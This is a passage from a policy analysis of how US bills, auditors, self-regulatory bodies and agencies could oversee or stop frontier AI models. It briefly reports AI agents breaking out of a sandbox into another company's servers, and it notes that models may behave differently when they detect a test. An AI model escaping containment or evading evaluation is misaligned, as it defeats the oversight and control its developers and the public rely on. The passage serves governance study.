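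Slow rulemaking may be as big an obstacle as free speech. Congress would have to grant the licensing power clearly, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The agency would then usually have to publish draft rules, answer comments and defend the final rules in court. Mark and Scher identify these constraints on rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approval schemes. Congress could write the first standards into the law or authorise temporary rules, but it would need to let the agency update the standards, which would otherwise soon be out of date.

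A company that holds a licence may have a constitutional right to a fair procedure before losing it, but a hearing can sometimes come after a suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, but required a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could probably stop a dangerous test similarly, if the law gave the developer a quick way to challenge the order.

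### Who could stop a model under the current bills

The American AI Security Act, proposed in September 2026, relies on review by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA knows more than almost any other public body about breaking into computers and can compare a model's capabilities with those foreign governments already have. A statute could also give it the power to compel developers, which it now lacks. But the agency works in secret and has no special expertise in pathogens. If it refused to approve a model on classified grounds, the developer would struggle to contest the refusal and outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sensible.

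The SAFE AI Act would have the Commerce Department vet AI models before deployment. An outline described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, followed it with a discussion draft in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

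The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight as well, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October makes a model much harder to stop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

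The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself and would have to petition a federal court, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Courts weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to grant an ordinary injunction.

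| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Internal deployment and release |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has no approval | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent catastrophe of one of three kinds | Release and use |
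| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Possible catastrophic harm | Models already running |

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower than licensing. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Homeland Security Department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Even for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. But the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently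 expensive model, so a laboratory that used its model only for research might not be covered.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these tests differ. If OpenAI had told the Commerce Department on 19 July that its agents were inside another company's servers, officials could reasonably have argued under the SAFE outline that the danger was serious and immediate. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have had to persuade a judge that the same agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which would have been very hard to show from what anyone knew at the time. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would also have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, which is a long time in an emergency.

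The June export controls gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want a judge involved. The procedure in its draft also resembles the one the Supreme Court required for film censors, which might make it easier to defend if judges treated models as speech. But even the film rule lets censors briefly block a film while a court decides. A better compromise would let officials stop a model for a fixed number of days and require them to convince a judge before extending the order.

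Other provisions further weaken the case for the draft. Under them, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define an acceptably safe model, and Congress would override the main state laws on frontier AI. Hashim does consider the draft's rules on company security and containment failures useful. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the wording on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

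The stronger bills would also be slow to take full effect. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its duties would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would begin in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face break-in.

### The main objections

The most serious technical objection to licensing is that nobody can yet test a model well enough to show that it is safe. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and the model never tries to escape. The developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of escape attempts is below one in 1,000 (by a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of tests). At 100,000 similar tasks a day, there could still be up to 100 attempts daily. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. These limits hold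 only if the model behaves the same way when it can detect a test.

Drug regulators have the same problem, because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000. They approve useful drugs anyway and keep collecting reports after the drugs go on sale. That approach only partly suits AI, because a model that escapes could do far more damage than one patient's bad reaction. But a regulator can require a sealed sandbox, live monitoring and a tested way to shut the agents down, all of which inspectors know how to check, without having to certify that the model is harmless. For now, a licence to run a dangerous test would rest on better evidence than a certificate that a finished model is safe.

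Licences can also protect established companies from competition. In the 2026 financial year the FDA charged more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, and the required trials usually cost far more. A large AI developer can hire lawyers and wait for a decision, while a start-up may run out of money first. Existing companies would have the most influence over the standards, because they employ many of the experts.

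Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller models and charging new companies less, as the FDA does when it waives the fee for a small company's first application. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford a safety review. Delay is harder to fix, and requiring a company licence would be especially risky for competition because a newcomer would need approval before it had built anything to show investors. Permits for particular tests or releases would harm competition less if the regulator had to meet its deadlines.

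Officials could also abuse the power to refuse a licence. Conner already sees this danger in the government's informal requests. Supporters of licensing can answer that a statute would add published criteria and a right of appeal, which those requests lack. These protections work only if courts act quickly, because a developer that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its customers to a competitor.

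A strict licence might also drive work abroad, but that depends heavily on whether the licence is for training or release. A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and a release licence would likewise cover any model offered to Americans, wherever the developer had trained it. A training licence would be easier to avoid, because a company could rent a data centre in a country that doesn't require a licence.

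Moving is expensive, though, because frontier developers depend on large clusters of chips, large amounts of electricity and researchers who may not want to leave California. Congress could also apply the rule to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule still wouldn't bind foreign companies training models in their own countries, so American developers could lose ground to competitors whose governments demand less.

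## Outside auditors and industry self-regulation

Someone has to check that developers meet the terms of their licences, and few governments employ enough people who can. Private auditors could do much of that work under a public agency's supervision. The FRONTIER Act would license competing auditors, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would prefer a single standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers.

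### How an audit works

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as outsiders using secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from a rule that required audits. They are also among the few people with experience of this work.

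An auditor first sets the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. At OpenAI, an auditor who examined only the models would have missed the flawed package service and the fact that managers had not heard about the earlier warning.

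The auditor then needs access to records, computers and people. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to provide everything reasonably necessary for a compliance audit, including staff to interview. To protect its secrets, the developer could make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These limits are reasonable for the details of a training method, but auditors without notes will struggle to compare two accounts of the same decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

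Next, the auditor tests the company's claims. Suppose a developer promises to monitor every hacking test as it runs, and has run 1,000 tests this year. If 5% of them ran without monitoring, an auditor who picked 59 at random and read the logs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because the sample comes from the developer's own list, the auditor also has to check that the list is complete by comparing it with records the testing team doesn't control, such as those showing which chips ran which jobs. The auditor could also set off an alarm without warning and time the response.

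The auditor's report explains what the audit covered, how much confidence it provides, and what the auditor concluded and why. The developer can correct factual errors but should have no influence over the conclusions. The developer's board gets the full report, and the public may get a redacted one. Because a developer can change a model within days, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and a further review after any major release or serious incident.

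If an audit is voluntary, the developer decides what to do about a bad finding. The developer may also control what outsiders learn, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's most informative evidence from a published review.

### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

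Nobody can yet carry out an audit at levels 3 or 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, such as a large hidden training run. Until then, auditors will be much better at finding carelessness than lies. They will be most useful to honest companies that have overlooked a problem, and they may give dishonest companies undeserved favourable reports.

In a related objection, Khan says the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a strong objection to having auditors assess whether a model would ever deceive its developer. But auditors can already check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet and whether one team's warning reached another team's managers. Two of the main failures in July were of these kinds.

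### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the week that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would write audits into federal law and override state laws on the same subjects. Illinois had a law on yearly audits and Virginia had one on independent verification organisations, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Virginia's imposed no requirements.

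The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer and counts their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
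| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; register; have a compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The spending test improves on California's law, which uses only revenue. But a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

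A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports, keep a public register of large developers, and license and oversee the verification organisations.

An outside firm would check in the yearly compliance audit whether a developer had followed its own framework. A verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

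That test could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing an accident that cost $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if the developer's customers got most of the benefits and everyone shared the losses. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their models' benefits.

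### What follows a bad finding

A verification organisation would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it from the Under Secretary. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the Under Secretary would receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the fixes.

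But the developer might not have to make the recommended fixes. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for withholding access or failing to respond, but no express penalty for refusing a fix. The Under Secretary's rules could make some fixes compulsory. The daily penalties, like the state fines, would be too small to worry the largest developers.

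If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full written one. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process is much faster than the court petition in Anthropic's draft bill.

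The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would discourage a repeat of the June export controls, although officials might give a different reason for restricting a model.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this. If the models involved had crossed the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report a "loss of control", which under the bill need not involve injury. The time limit for reporting might have started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents with forbidden internet access. But an emergency order would have required a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

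ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a serious incident. Employees could use that channel if they saw AI agents escape, but they might have no incident to report if they saw colleagues skip a promised test.

The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of July. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier three months later, the largest developers would have until late October 2028 to hire one. The first assessment might not arrive until April 2029, nearly three years after the Hugging Face break-in.

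### Who chooses the auditor

Under the July bill, a developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay for the work. Only a few companies would be in the top tier, so a verifier that lost one client by being strict might lose much of its income. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for results. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers are paying, it could also reward verifiers for being lenient.

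Credit ratings are a warning about relying on auditors paid by the companies whose products they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could switch to a more generous agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies had reputations to protect, but this didn't prevent the mistakes, which investors discovered too late.

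The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. A compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depended on the result. A verification organisation would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the market was still independent.

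The bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small firms might refuse the work without this protection, since one claim could ruin them. But the main penalty for a careless verifier would then be losing its licence, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms could do the job.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The updated bill would have the government assign evaluators to developers, let it order corrections backed by penalties, and create an Office of AI Security. Correction orders would address the July bill's most obvious weakness, and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

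In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the system. Better evidence about assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the auditors who measured factory pollution. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the existing system to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

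The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot be attributed to auditor assignment alone. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than checking an opinion about a frontier model. An assigned evaluator would have less reason to please the developer but could still be wrong.

Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

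Neither version of the FRONTIER Act has become law. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to vote on the July bill in September. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

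Most American firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is funded by its members, and it writes rules for them, inspects their offices, investigates complaints, and can fine or expel firms. The SEC supervises FINRA and reviews its rules and major decisions. A similar body for AI would have experienced engineers setting the tests, and could pay them without waiting for Congress to approve a budget.

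On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body along these lines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Frazier wrote that AI laboratories and lawmakers had come to support the idea by mid-August. Congress had not created such a body by early December.

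The Council on Foreign Relations article raises five questions about these plans, covering independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST helped write it. The article argues that the FINRA model could work, but that whether the public trusts it will depend on its design.

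FINRA tries to protect its independence by having more public members than industry members on its board. That helps less if the public members develop industry interests. The council proposal would instead let only neutral funders pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested", though AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This seems right, because a biased standard affects every later test, and writing standards costs far less than running the tests. But someone neutral still has to provide the money, and Congress has so far given CAISI very little.

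A self-regulatory body for AI would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. A single body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a prime target for spies, because a method for getting a frontier model to write new cyberweapons would be valuable to a foreign military. Intelligence agencies could help protect the body, but they might then take it over. Without their involvement, it might not examine the abilities that matter most to national security.

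A voluntary body would have weak access at first, since a company could withhold its most worrying model. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers, by contrast, would have a legal right to see records and systems. Both plans would compete for the same few experts, most of whom now work in the private sector. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for, particularly if it ignores public concerns such as privacy and jobs.

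Measurement may be the hardest of the five. Developers keep changing their models, so a certificate can become outdated. Researchers also have not agreed on what many test results mean. The body Hassabis proposed might have inspected GPT-5.6 before its launch, but it would have had no reason to look at the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Supervision and speed

Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks a private regulator modeled on FINRA would lose much of its speed once it had real power. Congress can't give a private group coercive power and leave it unsupervised, and courts have accepted private regulators when public officials supervise them and keep the final authority. The more power a private body has over unwilling companies, the more supervision it needs, which brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed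 to avoid.

Finance offers a precedent for industry self-regulation. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, stock exchanges largely governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. Self-regulation later proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions.

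Courts may limit how quickly a private regulator can shut out a firm. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage through an expedited process, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court found in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that it probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary. The court was concerned that expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the case. A private body that could keep a developer's models off the market would have similar power.

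Frazier's argument is strong for bans and expulsions. It matters less for most of an auditor's work, such as updating a test or reading logs, tasks he would leave to private organisations. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could stop a model directly under the FRONTIER Act, so a private body wouldn't need that power. Supervision would still slow the private body's most important decisions, but those are also the decisions where a mistake would harm a developer most.

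Frazier proposes several specialised bodies instead of a single AI FINRA. A cybersecurity body might answer to CISA, and a body for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set the minimum tests. Each supervising agency would already understand its subject, and could compare competing evaluators and step in if one repeatedly missed serious risks.

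Splitting the evaluation by subject would suit a biological test much better than a containment failure, because no existing agency clearly covers agents that coordinate with one another or managers who miss a warning. It could also leave three sets of experts examining the same model while nobody examined the company as a whole. Frazier acknowledges that companies might try to choose the most lenient body. CAISI's minimum tests would limit that if CAISI had enough staff to keep them current.

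### Agreed limits and antitrust law

Developers could also agree to restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested defining the limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

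Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects that measure does not capture. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at acting on their own. An outside auditor could reduce cheating by testing every developer's models on the same secret text, but the test would still miss the effects of reinforcement learning.

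Any agreement between AI companies to regulate themselves must comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits. If the leading AI companies agreed not to release models above a certain ability, customers might argue that the companies had agreed to stop competing on quality. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

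A safety motive may not be enough to justify an agreement among competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, ruling that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. There is good reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. An agreement among AI developers could protect the public, but it could also protect the developers from a competitor with better safeguards.

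The antitrust risk of self-regulation depends on what companies agree to. The risk is lower when one company adopts and publishes a limit independently and rivals decide for themselves whether to follow. Courts also tend to be more lenient towards shared technical standards that leave companies free to compete. The risk is greater when competitors promise one another that they will delay products, or when they exchange detailed release plans.

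One existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to a CQ-Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) identifies it as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the draft Great American AI Act would extend through the 2035 fiscal year. The 2015 law could help a developer warn others about how its agents had broken out of a sandbox, but it would probably not protect an agreement to limit what models can do from antitrust liability.

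To be protected from antitrust suits, developers would need Congress to pass an exemption or the president to approve a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Finance again offers a precedent. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange under antitrust law for cutting off his connections to its members without a hearing. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit, largely because the SEC supervised them. The supervision that Frazier expects to slow down a private AI regulator might therefore also protect its members from antitrust suits.

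## Coordination among agencies within one government

Most plans for overseeing frontier AI assign work to more than one public agency. Frazier, for example, would have CISA supervise one set of private evaluators and the health department supervise another. Political scientists and lawyers have studied such arrangements for more than fifty years, and the failures they describe are predictable. Several of these failures occurred in the US federal government in 2026.

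### When a second overseer helps

The classic defence of duplication is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a pilot who had a rudder problem but landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Airliners are reliable because they carry more equipment than they need. Landau thought that reformers who abolished every duplicate office to save money were removing the same protection from government. He warned that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

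Suppose one overseer catches 70% of a developer's violations. A second, equally good and working independently, catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, which is another 21%. Together they catch 91%.

Adding a second overseer may make both less diligent, though. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a political leader or legislature that chooses how many agencies should do a job, while each agency chooses how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one, because each can leave the effort to the others. If two overseers each slacken to catching 40% of problems, together they miss 36% (60% of 60%) and catch 64%, which is less than one diligent overseer would catch. Adding the second helps only if both still catch more than about 45%.

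In Ting's model, duplication is most useful when the agencies want something different from the people who created them. If Congress thought the Commerce Department was too friendly to AI companies, it would have a reason to give a second agency the same job. Congress would have less reason to do so if one of the agencies already shared its aims, and perhaps none if it could credibly threaten to take the job away from an agency that neglected it.

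Overseers can also miss the same violations. Suppose a fifth of violations never appear in the developer's records, and each of two overseers finds seven-eighths of those that do. Each still catches 70% alone, but together they catch only 79%, because neither can find the unrecorded fifth. State and federal offices that all read the same company's incident reports would have this problem. A whistleblower or an inspector with access to the computers would add more than another office reading the same reports.

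After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, partly because any new guard might help a thief. Sharing an AI laboratory's secrets with more agencies carries the same risk. If each agency has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, sharing them with five agencies raises the chance of a leak to nearly 10%.

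### Overlaps, gaps and chains

Landau wrote about agencies that do the same job. In 2006 the legal scholar Jacob Gersen described the opposite case, a gap between agencies' authority, which he called underlapping jurisdiction. The testing of unreleased models was close to a pure example in July 2026.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four ways Congress can divide authority among agencies. Congress may give two agencies the same function, as with antitrust enforcement. It may give them neighbouring parts of one subject, or different missions in the same place, such as policing and conservation on land along the border. It may also require every agency involved to approve a project, such as a power line across federal land, so that any of them can block it.

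Under the last arrangement, adding agencies reduces the share of violations that get dealt with, which is the opposite of Landau's result. The 91% figure applies when whichever agency finds a violation can deal with it. Suppose instead that one agency finds 70% of violations and reports them to a second, which alone has the power to act and does so in 70% of cases. Only 49% of violations then get dealt with. If a third office also has to agree and does so 70% of the time, the figure falls to 34%.

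| Arrangement | Violations dealt with |
|---|---|
| One overseer at 70% | 70% |
| Two independent overseers at 70% | 91% |
| Two overseers who slacken to 40% | 64% |
| Two at 70% who rely on the same incomplete records | 79% |
| One finds violations, another must act, both at 70% | 49% |

American oversight of frontier AI has mostly been a chain of this kind. CAISI tests models but cannot restrict them, and the officials who can restrict them don't have to read its results. The system works more like the 49% case than the 91% case that the number of offices might suggest.

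Congress keeps dividing authority among agencies for reasons that have little to do with how well the division works. Freeman and Rossi write that committees try to win a share of any new power for the agencies they oversee. Members can then take credit for what those agencies do well and blame other agencies for failures. Dividing authority can also make a deal possible. Lawmakers who disagree about car emissions may refuse to put either the Environmental Protection Agency or the Transportation Department in sole charge, but accept giving the subject to both, because the result will probably fall somewhere between what each agency would choose alone. A bargain over AI between members who fear accidents and members who fear losing to China could easily divide authority in the same way.

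Merging the agencies later is rarely possible politically, so Freeman and Rossi consider coordination more promising. The mildest tool is consultation, which may be optional or compulsory. A stronger version requires the deciding agency to respond publicly to the advice it receives, and a still stronger one requires it to follow the advice unless it can justify not doing so. Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what, or write rules together, as the environmental and road safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy in 2010. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on how to work better, based a set of recommendations on Freeman and Rossi's study.

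Agreements between agencies are a weak remedy on their own. By 2010, more than 15 federal agencies oversaw American food safety, with 71 agreements among them, and government auditors had still found their coordination ineffective. In June 2026, a duty for the Commerce Department to respond publicly to CAISI's findings on Fable would have been more useful, and would have delayed the department by a day or two at most. In a real emergency, the department could have acted first and explained afterwards.

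Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing how much agencies' powers overlap with how closely the agencies work together. Agencies may work together closely or not at all, whether or not their powers overlap. Legislators who confuse the two may respond to poor coordination by abolishing a useful overlap. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, points out that writing coordination into law can blur who in the executive branch is accountable and make agencies harder for the president to direct.

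### A voluntary forum in Britain

Britain has tried to get regulators to cooperate without changing their powers. In July 2020 its competition authority, its privacy regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications, set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member the next year. The forum has a small staff and publishes a yearly plan for joint work, but it cannot make decisions for its members or settle disputes between them.

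The forum has been useful where two members had real powers that could be used for conflicting aims. When Google planned to block a common method of tracking people in its Chrome browser, the change could have improved privacy but also strengthened Google's hold on advertising. In 2021 the privacy and competition regulators published a joint view of how their aims fitted together. They then worked together on the promises that the competition authority accepted from Google in 2022. Working separately, they might have given the company contradictory orders. In 2024 the forum also began a one-year trial of a single advice service for companies whose AI products raised questions for more than one regulator.

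In 2021, a House of Lords committee wanted to give the regulators legal duties to cooperate, but the government did not put the forum on a statutory footing. The regulators have mostly cooperated anyway. Each has its own statute, staff and budget, so none has much to fear from sharing its work, and no minister can easily tell one to stop attending.

Voluntary coordination handles overlap among established regulators fairly well, but it does almost nothing to close gaps in oversight, because the forum cannot supply a power that all its members lack. After a laboratory accident, the four regulators could share everything they knew within a day and still be unable to order the laboratory to keep its agents offline. AISI, which would understand the accident best, is not a member.

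### Who spoke for Washington

CAISI had none of the protections that the British regulators enjoy. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, and the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

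Sources told CNN's Gold that in May the White House made CAISI delete the announcement of its latest testing agreements, a few days after publication, because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump was planning to sign. CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. The exclusion from meetings did the most damage to coordination, because CAISI's only power is to advise and it can't advise in meetings it doesn't attend.

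Some officials wanted the NSA to run the tests, but others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk while the White House worked closely with it. After the June shutdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access to Anthropic's models, while an official on the National Economic Council pushed for terms that suited the industry better. Transformer calls the June decision the result of "a war of influence" among people close to the president.

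It was reasonable to involve several departments, but nobody below the president clearly had final authority. Developers that disliked one department's answer could ask another, and those that wanted to comply could not be sure whose instructions to follow.

By autumn, the administration was moving the work towards the White House. In October it planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, a change that a White House official blamed on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News quoted two former officials as saying that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director because Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and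 the head of NIST was filling in.

Moving the testers closer to decision-makers would shorten the chain. If officials had acted on 90% of CAISI's findings instead of 70%, the 49% in the earlier example would have risen to 63%. Supporters also hope that the centre will gain prominence and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. An informal arrangement increases that risk because it leaves no written record of who can change a report. The move would also weaken Landau's protection, since testers who answer to the White House are less likely to notice or announce its mistakes.

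### Clayton's task force

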